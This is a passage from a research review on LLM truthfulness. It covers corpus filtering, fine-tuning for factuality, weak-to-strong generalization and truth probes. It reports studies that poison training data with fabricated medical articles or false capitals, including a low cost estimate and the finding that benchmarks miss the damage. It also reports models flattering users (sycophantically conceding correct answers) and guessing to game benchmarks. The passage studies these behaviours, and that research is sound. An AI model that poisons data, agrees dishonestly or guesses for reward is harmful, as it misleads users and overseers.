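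Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, proposed a way to measure hidden knowledge, the amount by which a model's internal knowledge exceeds its external knowledge. For each question, they pair every correct answer with every incorrect one and count how often a score ranks the correct answer higher. The result measures external knowledge if the score is the probability that the model gives the answer, and internal knowledge if the score comes from a probe on the model's activations. Across three open models, the internal measure was higher by an average of 40% in relative terms, equivalent to a rise from 50% to 70%. Sometimes the probe ranked the correct answer above all the others although the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts.

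Both measures compare answers that somebody has already written down, so they test recognition, which is easier than recall. The probe also has an advantage over the output, because researchers train it on answers they have marked as correct or incorrect. A model can compute more than one answer, as Joshi and colleagues' arithmetic models did, and the researchers' labels then determine which one a probe detects.

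Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that, in some settings, common probes classified statements less accurately than the models did when prompted. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs. The researchers used the models' written reasoning to confirm that they held these beliefs. Every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models told to lie. A detector that used the written reasoning did best, with 82% balanced accuracy, partly because the researchers had selected beliefs that were visible in that reasoning.

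*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) argues that truth probes may measure a model's internal belief, which can differ from the facts. The probes' readings helped predict whether a model would retract an answer. This interpretation fits the role-play results and most of the evidence for hidden knowledge. A model can say something false because of its instructions, the user's opinion or an unlucky choice of token, while its activations still favour the answer it has the most support for.

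Reading a model's activations could therefore produce more truthful answers than the model's output, particularly where the wrong answers are scattered and the right one has the most support in the corpus. This would not make the answers more truthful than the majority of the model's sources. To show that a probe can do better than the majority, we would need a case where most of the corpus repeats an error, the model repeats it too, and a probe trained on other subjects still marks it as false. Models trained on planted errors would be a good place to look, because researchers know exactly how many documents give each answer.

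## Changing the corpus: filtering, poisoning and rewriting

Developers choose what goes into a corpus, so they could try to make a model more truthful by removing false text before training. They already discard most of the web, but for other reasons. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) describe in *The FineWeb Datasets* how they turned 96 snapshots from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, into FineWeb, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens.

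### How developers filter web text

Many filters are simple rules. A blocklist removes adult websites, a language classifier removes pages that are probably not in English, and other rules remove text that isn't normal prose. FineWeb drops a page if at most 12% of its lines end with punctuation, or if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. Penedo and colleagues, who built FineWeb, kept the rules that most improved the benchmark scores of small test models. An article full of myths passes all of these rules if it has ordinary sentences and paragraphs.

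Developers also remove near-copies. FineWeb's program computes 112 numerical fingerprints from each page's five-word sequences and divides them into 14 groups of eight. Two pages count as duplicates if all eight fingerprints match in at least one group. If the pages share a fraction $s$ of their five-word sequences, the chance of this is

$$1-(1-s^8)^{14},$$

which is 77% when $s = 0.75$ but only 5% when $s = 0.5$. Retellings of a myth in different words share far fewer sequences than that, so they all stay in.

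When Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates across all of FineWeb's snapshots, they lost up to 90% of the text in the oldest snapshots, and in one from 2013 the text they kept was worse for training than the text they deleted. So FineWeb removes duplicates only within each snapshot, and a page that stays online for years can appear in the corpus dozens of times. Frequency matching gives such a page more weight than one that soon disappeared, regardless of which is right.

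The strictest filter produced FineWeb-Edu, a smaller corpus of educational text. A Llama 3 model scored 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and a much smaller model learned to predict those scores. Penedo and colleagues kept only pages with a score of at least 3, which left 1.3 trillion tokens. *EngGPT2* (2026), which describes a later model trained partly on FineWeb-Edu, reports that the filter removed about 92% of the data.

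The scoring instructions award points for relevance to school subjects, coherent writing and suitability for teaching children, but not for accuracy. They withhold points from material that is too advanced for schoolchildren. A clear lesson that repeats an old textbook error, such as the claim that each taste has its own region of the tongue, could therefore score higher than the research article that refutes it.

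Style alone can change the score that FineWeb-Edu's classifier gives a web page. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a model reword 100,000 pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information the same. The average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, with increases in all 26 subject areas, and about 6% of pages passed the filter only after rewording.

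Other developers train a classifier to tell a small set of trusted documents from ordinary web pages, then keep the pages that look most like the trusted ones. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025), Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues concluded that "quality" in this sense is close to similarity to the trusted documents in style or subject. Classifiers also differ in what they rate as high quality. When *Nemotron-CC* (2024) compared FineWeb-Edu's classifier with a popular alternative, only 368 websites were among the top 1,000 for both.

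Filters for harmful content can miss falsehoods. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) applied two such filters to training texts built around seven false claims. The filters flagged at most 2.25% of the texts about any one claim, but over 75% of texts that gave bad medical or risky financial advice.

### Whether filtering makes models more accurate

Filtering for educational text raises exam scores. Penedo and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens of either FineWeb or FineWeb-Edu, the part of FineWeb filtered for educational text. The FineWeb-Edu model scored 37% on MMLU, which covers school and university subjects, compared with 33% for the FineWeb model. On ARC, a test of school science, it scored 57% compared with 46%.

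These gains don't show that the filtered text was more accurate. A corpus with more lessons covers more exam material, even if its error rate is unchanged. Nait Saada and colleagues found that classifiers tend to keep text that resembles the benchmarks, and that the filter that worked best for the easier part of ARC used ARC's own questions as its trusted set. *SmolLM2* (2025) found that FineWeb-Edu beat another filtered corpus on exam questions but did worse on two common-sense tests.

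There is much less evidence about myths. Gao and colleagues tried a quality filter that raised their model's TruthfulQA score by less than three points, which was no more than the gain from training on extra text.

A filter that ignores truth can still reduce myths if it removes more of the pages that repeat them. Suppose $m$ pages repeat a myth and $c$ pages give the right answer, and a filter keeps a fraction $a$ of the first group and $b$ of the second. The right answer is then more common in the filtered corpus if

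$$\frac{b}{a} > \frac{m}{c}.$$

In the earlier example, 70 pages say that people use only 10% of their brains and 30 say otherwise. For correct pages to outnumber mistaken ones, the filter would have to keep them at more than 2.3 times the rate. An educational filter might manage this for a myth that spreads mainly through advertisements and message boards, but not for one that teachers repeat. Exam scores don't measure how often the filter keeps either kind of page.

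With enough computing power, filtering may not even improve prediction. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, compared 670 million tokens of unfiltered web text with five filtered versions. Filtering helped small models and short training runs, but larger models did best with the unfiltered text if they trained for long enough. They estimate that training on all of Common Crawl would beat training on one standard filtered version at about $10^{30}$ calculations, roughly 2,000 times as many as in the largest training runs they knew of.

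This result concerns how well models predict text, and a model can improve at that by learning myths. Mohri and colleagues accept that enough copies of "The capital of France is Copenhagen" would teach a model the wrong capital, but they argue that such text is rare. To check this, they searched Common Crawl for pages related to exam questions in four subjects and had a model classify them. For astronomy, an average of 2.03 pages per question supported the correct answer and 0.14 refuted it. In all four subjects, supporting pages were at least twelve times as common as refuting ones. But few exam questions are about popular misconceptions, so the check provides little evidence about cases where most pages might be wrong.

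No one seems to have filtered a full pretraining corpus for truth. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) did so for the much smaller datasets used in fine-tuning. One obstacle is the computation required. Even FineWeb-Edu's small classifier, which only had to recognise a kind of writing, took 6,000 hours of processor time. The larger obstacle is identifying which claims are true. A filter that relied on a model trained on the web would tend to keep the myths that model had learned and might delete the corrections.

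### Adding medical misinformation

Researchers have also added falsehoods to training data to see how many it takes to change a model. For a 2025 article in *Nature Medicine*, Alber and colleagues inserted false medical articles written by AI into the Pile, a public training corpus, and trained models on the result. NYU Langone, the medical centre behind the research, reports that replacing as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly increased the risk of harmful answers.

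The effect fell slowly as the dose fell. Kowatek's *It's remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, a repost of a news article, reports that over 10% of answers contained wrong information when vaccine misinformation made up 0.01% of the corpus, and over 7% were harmful at 0.001%. Some of these would have been harmful without any poisoning. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* gives the increase in harmful answers at the smallest dose as 4.8%. If that figure is relative to the rate for clean models, the increase is only about a third of a percentage point.

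In a larger attack, the models also gave more harmful answers about medical topics that the false articles had not covered. Yet the poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on five standard medical benchmarks. These benchmarks cover a wide range of medical knowledge, so a change in what a model writes about a few subjects may not show in its scores. The poisoned models were not repaired by prompting, instruction tuning or access to reference material.

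Alber and colleagues had more success checking the models' answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between medical concepts. This caught 91.9% of harmful answers, with a precision of 81.3%, so about one in five of the answers it flagged was harmless. Like a truth filter, the check depends on a source that somebody already trusts, but that source has to cover only medicine.

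### False capitals and a guessing game

A model that gives a false answer when asked directly may not use that answer in other contexts. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) further trained eight models on text that named the wrong capital for certain countries, as in "The capital of France is Berlin". The main dose was 1,000 statements per false capital. Control models trained on the same text with the true capitals.

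Tian and Rizoiu first compared the probabilities that the models gave to the true and false capitals as completions of simple sentences. After training on the false text, the models gave the false capital the higher probability in 95.8% to 100% of cases.

Then they tested the models in a game with a board of eight cities, including the true and false capitals. The model answered seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities, and a fixed program picked the city that best fit the answers. The program picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with the control models. Its accuracy fell by 3.3 to 26.4 points, because inconsistent answers often led it to a city that was neither the true nor the false capital.

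The game partly hides wrong answers, because any two cities differ on four of the seven questions and the program can correct one mistake. But most of the gap existed before the program made its choice. On a single question that separated the two capitals, the smallest model favoured the false side 42% of the time, compared with 27% to 29% for the controls. Training had almost completely changed how the model finished a familiar sentence, but had changed its answers to a differently worded question much less.

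A correct direct answer could also be misleading. With 500 statements per capital, the smallest model still favoured the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, but its preference had shrunk almost to nothing, which a test of its top answer cannot detect. Those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which the program switched from the true capital to the false one.

General benchmarks did not show the damage here either. Training on false capitals lowered one model's MMLU score by 4.4 points, only 0.3 points more than training on true ones did.

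Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested 183 arsonists. In fact, 183 people had faced legal action, and police had charged 24 for allegedly lighting fires deliberately. In 15 of 36 summaries and briefings, models trained on 100 passages with the false claim asserted that there had been arson arrests, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text.

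The models often repeated the story of the arrests without giving a number. When the posts gave the correct figure of 24 but kept the misleading wording, models still claimed that people had been arrested for arson. Correcting only the figures in a corpus would therefore leave much of the falsehood in place.

### Why a few uncontested documents can be enough

A dose of 0.001% is still 20 million tokens in a corpus of two trillion. Alber and colleagues estimated that an attack on a model with a corpus of that size would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. If a model matches frequencies, how often it gives a false answer to a question depends on the share of documents addressing that question that give the false answer, regardless of the size of the rest of the corpus.

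One of their false articles was a fabricated study claiming that it is safe to operate on the brain without anaesthesia. This claim is so rare that hardly anyone has written to refute it. If 100 pages cite the study and five warn against the practice, about 95% of the pages on that question repeat the falsehood. Another 100 pages claiming that vaccines cause autism would barely change the proportions, because a great many pages already explain why that claim is false.

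Rebuttals repeat the right answer, and they often also quote the myth and call it a myth, which helps a model associate the claim with certain kinds of text. Nothing in the corpus labels the fabricated study as false.

It is harder to say how contested a topic is in practice. The 60 medical topics that Alber and colleagues considered averaged over 200,000 mentions each in the corpus. But a page can mention a vaccine without addressing a particular false claim about it, so even on a popular topic, a few documents can determine the model's answer to some questions.

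The false capitals may not be a real counterexample, because the models had trained earlier on the countless pages that give Paris as the capital of France, and the 1,000 new statements that outweighed those pages repeated the falsehood without contradiction. The same 1,000 statements scattered through the original corpus might well have had no effect. *Believe It or Not* found that even late training was less effective when a claim was egregiously false, which fits the idea that conflicting knowledge makes a falsehood harder to instill. A direct test would plant equal numbers of documents for a disputed claim and an undisputed one in the same corpus.

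### Reasons to keep false text

If poisoning works, removing falsehoods should help, but a model trained without any may be worse at recognising one when a user states it. The four-token corpus of Ravfogel and colleagues gives some support to this worry, because no truth direction formed when every text was accurate. Deleting every page that mentions a myth would also delete the pages that debunk it.

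Research on toxic language suggests something similar. According to Mohri and colleagues' summary, *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Kenneth Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that training on toxic text improves a model's internal representations, which makes toxic behaviour easier to remove in post-training. The idea is that a model can suppress a feature more cleanly if it has learned to represent it separately.

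This applies only partly to factual truth. Toxic text is usually recognizable from its words, while a false sentence can look almost the same as a true one. Suppressing toxicity also doesn't require putting anything in its place, but a model that avoids a false answer must still have learned the true one. And if most of the corpus repeats a myth, the model may represent the myth as true, so suppressing what it represents as false would make the model less truthful.

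Another proposal is to train models on falsehoods labeled as false. Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025) call this model immunization in *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*. They collected 1,611 false claims from fact-checkers and paired each with a correction. They then fine-tuned four models on a mixture of these pairs and about 30,600 ordinary questions and answers, with the false claims making up 5% of the examples.

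The average TruthfulQA score rose from 40.1% to 52.5%, and the models rejected 76.0% of 200 new false claims, up from 45.8%. Their MMLU scores fell by only half a point. The training taught the models more than a list of corrections. When the false claims in training were all about health, the model rejected 84% of new false claims about health, 69% of those about science and 62% of those about politics.

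The immunized models may have learned a habit of disagreeing. A model that rejected every claim would reject all 200, and TruthfulQA also favours models that tend to disagree. Testing the models on true claims that sound surprising would help show whether they can tell true claims from false ones or just tend to disagree. Raza and colleagues also compare the immunized models with the originals, not with models fine-tuned on the ordinary questions alone, so some of the gain could come from extra training of any kind.

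Immunization also takes place after pretraining, in models already trained on plenty of false text, so it can't show whether a corpus should contain falsehoods. But it does suggest a way to include them, by pairing every false claim with the right answer. In *Believe It or Not*, by contrast, models absorbed a document's claims despite a warning at the top.

### Rewriting the corpus with a model

A developer could have a model correct false pages instead of deleting them. In June 2025 Elon Musk announced a plan of this kind for Grok, xAI's chatbot. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" with Grok*, the next version of Grok would rewrite this corpus, "adding missing information and deleting errors", and xAI would then retrain it on the result. Musk argued that models trained on uncorrected data learn too much garbage. He also asked users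 of X, his social network, to contribute "divisive facts" that were politically incorrect but true.

The Decoder objected that the plan would push Grok further toward its owner's political opinions, noting that in February 2025 an xAI employee had instructed Grok to ignore sources that described Musk or Donald Trump as spreading misinformation. xAI called the change unauthorised and reversed it. In October 2025 xAI launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by Grok. The project resembles the plan, but publishing an encyclopedia is different from replacing a training corpus.

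Political motives aside, a model could correct many errors. In the example of the 100 pages about the human body, the most common answer is right on every question except the one about the brain. A model that rewrote every page to give the most common answers would raise the average page from 5.7 correct answers out of ten to nine.

But the rewriting also removes the 30 pages that were right about the brain. A better training method, or a model that gave more weight to neurologists, could have found the truth in the original corpus. In the rewritten corpus, all 100 pages repeat the myth. Any mistake the rewriter makes consistently becomes a coherent error of this kind, even if no human writer had made it.

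*Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* (2025) describes a small example of such inheritance. Researchers fine-tuned a model to give advice about universities, using text that Google's Gemini had generated, and it became less reliable. For example, it described a nonexistent "Bachelor of Medicine at Stanford". That degree was not in the training text, but the text described other nonexistent programmes, such as a master's degree in data science at Harvard Medical School. The model had learned to invent plausible degrees, not just to repeat Gemini's. All four types of error that the researchers found in the model's answers also appeared in Gemini's text.

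Rewriting can also make an error more persuasive without changing its content. Developers already use models to reword web pages in the style of Wikipedia, which raises the pages' scores on educational filters. Models tend to learn more from formal text than from informal text when the two conflict. A myth from a message board could therefore become more influential in the next corpus just because a model had reworded it.

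A rewriter that could consult medical studies or run calculations might correct myths it would otherwise repeat. Using several models to check one another would help less if they had all learned the same myth. Developers could also keep the original pages alongside the rewritten ones to preserve the correct ones. In the example, though, the combined corpus would have 170 pages that repeat the brain myth and 30 that correct it, so the share of correct pages would still fall from 30% to 15%.

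## Fine-tuning: toward truth or toward approval

Developers can also leave the corpus unchanged and train the model further. This post-training could make the model more truthful by adding facts that the corpus lacked, or by teaching it to answer as its more reliable sources would. It could also change the model's goal from matching people's text to earning rewards for its answers.

Kalai and colleagues list three post-training methods from 2022 and 2023 that made models repeat fewer misconceptions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In a variant, a language model makes the comparisons. Direct preference optimization trains on the compared pairs without a separate reward model. The gains don't show whether the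 model learned the truth from the people who compared the answers or had already learned it from the corpus.

### Rewarding accurate claims

In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tried to reward accuracy itself. They first explain why training a model to predict text doesn't do this. Suppose a model nearly always answers "idk, probably Paris?" when asked where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. It is nearly always right, but its loss is very high whenever a page words the answer differently. A model that spreads its probability over many wordings and many cities will probably have a much lower loss, even though most of those cities are wrong.

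"Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality" had a model write several answers to the same request, such as one for a short biography, and scored each answer. It then used direct preference optimization to train the model to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair. One version of the score measured agreement with Wikipedia. GPT-3.5 split the answer into single claims, and a smaller model checked each claim against the relevant article. The other version used no reference text. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, a base model answered it 20 times, and the claim's score was the share of those answers that agreed on the most common answer.

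| Version of Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | Correct claims per biography | Wrong claims per biography | Accuracy, biographies | Accuracy, medical answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model trained on human preferences | 19.0 | 6.4 | 74.8% | 63.6% |
| Fine-tuned on sample answers only | 12.2 | 5.2 | 70.1% | 63.5% |
| Rewarded for agreeing with Wikipedia | 17.1 | 2.0 | 89.5% | 78.3% |
| Rewarded for consistency | 11.3 | 2.1 | 84.6% | 70.4% |

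Training with the Wikipedia reward cut the share of wrong claims by 58% in biographies and 40% in medical answers, compared with the chat model. The 59 people and 50 medical conditions in the test had not appeared in this training, so the model can't have learned facts about them there. The model must have learned to make more of the claims it was likely to get right and fewer of the others.

Human evaluators also found large gains, but they too checked the claims against Wikipedia, so strictly speaking the gains are in agreement with Wikipedia.

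The consistency reward is a form of majority voting. If a model gives a different date each time someone asks for a person's birthday, claims about that birthday score low, and training discourages them. The reward can reduce scattered errors like these, but it cannot separate a popular myth from its correction. If the model answers "10%" in 14 of 20 attempts at the question about brain use, any claim about brain use scores 0.7, whether it repeats the myth or corrects it, because the score depends only on the size of the largest group of matching answers.

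### Facts the model has not learned

If fine-tuning could also add facts reliably, developers could train a model on a long list of corrections. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when the training set contains true facts that a model has not learned. They asked PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google, about people, places and works, using ten different prompts. They counted a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly in 10 greedy attempts and 160 random ones, and 36% of the facts were unknown.

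They then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on other questions. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly. If the researchers stopped training when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, the unknown facts did little harm, because the model had learned few of them. After 50 passes it had memorised them all and had become less accurate on the test. A simple formula fitted these results well:

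$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|},$$

where $|D|$ is the size of the training set and each $N$ counts the facts of that kind that the model has learned. If half of the set is unknown, a model that learns only the known half should get 40.6% of the test questions right, and one that learns everything should get 36.4%.

The unknown facts were all true. But when the model trained only on them, its accuracy on questions the original model had always answered correctly fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% once it had memorised all the facts. This fits a common conjecture that training on unknown facts teaches a model to state things its earlier learning doesn't support.

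Gekhman and colleagues would class the right answer to the question about brain use as weakly known rather than unknown, because a base model that has learned it from 30% of pages sometimes gives it at higher temperatures but never at temperature zero. They also fine-tuned a model on weakly known facts alone. At the best stopping point, it answered 8.6% of other weakly known questions correctly. Training it until it had memorised all the fine-tuning facts raised that to 17.2%, but lowered its accuracy on the whole test from 39.2% to 35.4%. So training a model to give some of the right answers it usually misses did little to make it give the others.

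### Training on what a model believes

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* compared fine-tuning a model on verified text with fine-tuning it on text it had written itself. The verified text was Wikipedia articles about people, plots and medical terms. The researchers split the model's own answers into claims and chose which to keep in one of three ways: at random, by checking them against Wikipedia, or with a truth probe. They kept the same number of claims in every version, because short answers tend to be more accurate. The table shows the percentage of Mistral 7B's claims about new subjects that were correct.

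| Training text | Biographies | Plots | Medical terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 13.6% | 34.6% |
| Verified text | 54.9% | 34.4% | 56.8% |
| Model's own text, random claims | 53.4% | 52.1% | 41.1% |
| Model's own text, claims supported by Wikipedia | 69.5% | 67.5% | 60.9% |
| Model's own text, claims the probe marked as true | 76.6% | 70.9% | 68.8% |

The claims the probe selected were less accurate than the ones Wikipedia supported, yet training on the probe's selections gave better results. Two other models showed much the same pattern, and for plots, training on verified text made both less accurate than they were without training. The researchers suggest that verified text contains many claims unfamiliar to the model, which is the problem Gekhman and colleagues found. Filtering the verified text with the probe helped in nearly every case.

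But the training shortened Mistral's biographies from 63 claims to about 10 and raised the share it declined to write from 1% to 29%. Training Mistral on random claims from its own text, which also made its answers short, accounts for about half of the gain on biographies. The probe had learned from claims about other people, which a program had checked against Wikipedia, so the method also relied on information from outside the model.

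Mistral mainly learned to leave out claims it had little support for, and this carried over to another subject. After training only on plot summaries of films and novels, it got 68.6% of its claims in biographies right, more than twice its original score. It can't have learned about those people from the plot summaries.

Evidence from models' internal activations also suggests that post-training mostly uses knowledge the model already has. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) copied activations from true statements into models as they judged false ones, one layer and token at a time, to find where this moved the model's answer towards "true". In Llama 3.1 8B, these places were almost the same before and after post-training, with correlations of at least 0.98 on all seven datasets. Activations from the base model nearly always had this effect in the post-trained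 model too. Copying from the post-trained model to the base model often failed, so post-training had also created some new representations.

Fine-tuning that draws out what a model has learned makes its answers reflect that information more accurately, which is useful for rare facts about people and places. But if the model has learned a myth, this kind of training would probably reinforce it.

### A student that beats its teacher's labels

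If fine-tuning mainly draws out what a model has already learned, the answers it trains on don't all have to be right. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this directly at OpenAI. (Collin Burns had also led the work on contrast-consistent search.) They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then fine-tuned a much larger model on those flawed labels and compared it with a copy trained on correct ones. The share of the performance gap that the large model recovers is

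$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak}}.$$

In one experiment, a weak image classifier was right 56.6% of the time. A stronger model was right 64.2% of the time when it learned from the weak classifier's labels and 74.9% when it learned from correct labels. With the weak labels, it made up 7.6 of the 18.3 points between the weak classifier's accuracy and its own accuracy with correct labels, or 42%. It would have made up none of that gap if it had only imitated the weak classifier.

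On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when it was trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model. It recovered nearly 80% when the researchers changed the loss to also reinforce GPT-4's own confident predictions, even where these contradicted the labels. So a model can be more accurate than the labels it trains on.

How much the student recovers depends on the kind of mistakes in the labels. In a small experiment with science questions, Burns and colleagues flipped labels at random, and the student was substantially more accurate than its labels. When the mistakes instead came from a classifier that the student could reproduce exactly, it improved very little, although the labels were just as accurate. In a more extreme test, they added the weak model's verdict to every prompt, as in "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The student then recovered 0.2%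 of the gap, compared with about 20% without the verdict. The modified loss raised the 0.2% only to about 5%. Training doesn't remove errors that the student can easily predict, just as it doesn't remove coherent errors in a corpus.

Results were also weak on reward modelling, where a model predicts which of two ChatGPT answers people will prefer. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. First training them on the text of the answers, without the preferences, raised the share recovered by 10 to 20 percentage points. Burns and colleagues conclude that plain human feedback will probably work poorly for models that are much more capable than the people who rate them.

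Later work found limits elsewhere too. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) reports that in image classification the recovered share falls steadily as the gap between teacher and student widens. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the student's error that depend on how accurate and well calibrated the teacher is. It also warns against training for too long. Burns and colleagues had already found that their students often improved at first and then got worse as they learned the teacher's mistakes.

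A model can be more accurate than its fine-tuning labels without being more truthful than the text it first learned from. GPT-4's training text probably answered many of the test questions, so fine-tuning may have brought out correct answers the model had already learned. The image experiment partly addresses this, because the stronger model had never trained on labels of any kind. It is harder to remove the difference between a small model's mistakes and those of human raters. Larger students copied fewer of the small model's mistakes, perhaps because nothing in their earlier training had taught them to predict those mistakes. But they have had a great deal of practice at predicting the mistakes people make, so if human raters believe a myth, their errors may be much easier to learn than a small model's.

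### Sycophancy

A student that repeats the verdict in its prompt behaves much like an assistant that agrees with whatever its user says. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for this kind of agreement. When users suggested a wrong answer but said they were really not sure, accuracy fell by up to 27%. Llama 2 was the most affected and GPT-4 the least. When a user questioned its answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user attributed a poem to the wrong poet, assistants often discussed it as that poet's work, even though they could name the real author. Missing knowledge can't explain these errors, since the models had given the right answer or could give it when asked.

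To look for a cause, Sharma and colleagues examined 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's dataset of human preferences. GPT-4 described each pair of answers by 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which was closer to the user's views, and a regression predicted people's choices from those features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But people also tended to prefer truthful answers, and no single feature changed the chance that they would choose an answer by more than about six percentage points.

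When researchers used the preference model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 to pick the best of many candidate answers, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. The model's choices became more truthful when the researchers added a dialogue in which the user explicitly asked for the truth.

These results are harder to interpret because agreeing with a user is often correct. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore also judged whether each user's claim deserved agreement. In the dataset that Sharma and colleagues had used, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on answers from competing models, and only 1.5 points in a dataset with raters from five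 countries. The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate, as with accurate factual claims.

The exceptions matter more for truthfulness. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in favour of agreement on Chatbot Arena, but 2.3 points against it among the raters from five countries. So the reward for agreeing with a mistaken user depends heavily on who rates the answers and what they are asked to judge.

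Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found sources of sycophancy other than human raters. They trained a small Llama model on the scores of an automated judge whose instructions emphasised values such as empathy and social harmony. This model agreed inappropriately about 3 points more often than one trained with instructions that de-emphasised them. Across 14 finished models, with no further training, putting a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points.

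### Rewards for guessing

A model can also learn to state falsehoods when there is no user to please. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still invent facts after post-training because most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 25% sure of a birthday would therefore average a quarter of a point by guessing and nothing by declining to answer. They compare two models with the same knowledge, one that admits uncertainty and never makes anything up, and one that always guesses. The second scores higher, so developers who select for benchmark results will select for guessing.

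"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes changing how the main benchmarks are scored, because adding a few more hallucination tests would leave the incentive to guess in place. If a right answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost one, for example, guessing would raise a model's expected score only when it was more than 50% sure.

Human raters can create the same incentive. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and reward models learn this preference. A made-up answer can then receive a higher reward than an admission of ignorance, even when nobody involved believes a common misconception.

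### Truth directions before and after post-training

Du and colleagues found that post-training barely changes how a model's activations distinguish true from false statements about simple facts, even if it changes what the model says. They computed truth directions in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and used them to classify statements by the post-trained version's activations. On statements about which country a city is in, the base model's probe was 95.9% accurate, compared with 94.7% for a probe from the post-trained model itself. The difference was under four percentage points on all six datasets, and steering with either model's direction worked about equally well.

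The same methods did detect a change in how models refuse harmful requests. Removing the post-trained model's "refusal direction" from its activations cut its refusals from 98% to 1%, while removing the base model's refusal direction instead left them at 95%. So the truth direction is unlikely to have appeared stable just because the methods were too crude to detect a change.

Sycophantic lies, however, were harder for probes to detect in chat models than in base models. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* compared base and chat versions of Llama using probes trained on ordinary true and false statements. When the probes were tested on answers that a model had changed to agree with a user, their AUC was 0.74 in the base models, 0.62 in the 70-billion-parameter chat model and 0.59 in the 8-billion-parameter one. Qwen models showed a similar shift.

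These findings are compatible, because Du and colleagues used short, unambiguous statements that involve no user with an opinion. Post-training can leave a model's encoding of geography unchanged while making its encoding of agreement with a mistaken user less like that of an ordinary falsehood. Whether this shift helps cause sycophancy is unclear. The comparison covers post-training as a whole, so it can't separate the effect of training on human approval from that of the other stages, and the probes weren't very accurate in the base models either.

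### Rewards checked against the world

Some rewards don't depend on anyone's opinion. A program either passes its tests or fails them, and a proof checker accepts only valid proofs. A small calculation shows why such rewards matter when most people are wrong.

Reinforcement learning usually maximises the reward minus a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for moving away from the original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best possible model under this objective gives answer $y$ a probability proportional to

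$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward. Take a base model that gives the brain myth a probability of 70% and the correct answer 30%, and let $\beta$ be 0.25. A reward of 1 for the true answer and 0 for the myth raises the probability of the true answer from 30% to 96%. Now suppose the reward is the share of raters who approve of an answer, and the raters are as mistaken as the web pages, so that the myth earns 0.7 and the truth 0.3. The probability of the true answer then falls to 8%.

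Hiring more raters of the same kind would measure their average opinion more precisely but wouldn't change it. Better raters, such as physiologists or people with time to look things up, would help, and may explain some of the early gains against misconceptions. But a reward based on their judgement would still penalise a true answer that they all believed to be false. A reward based on an independent check of the answer would avoid this, and models have reached new research results with the help of such checks.

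The Wikipedia reward lies between these cases. It can correct a model that repeats a popular myth, provided the article is right, but it would count a true claim as an error if the article contradicted it.

Checked rewards also have limits. In the formula, an answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero, and in practice a model that never produces the right answer is never rewarded for it. Working in steps can help, because a model may be able to derive an answer it would never give directly. A check that scores only right and wrong answers also encourages guessing, as Kalai and colleagues describe.

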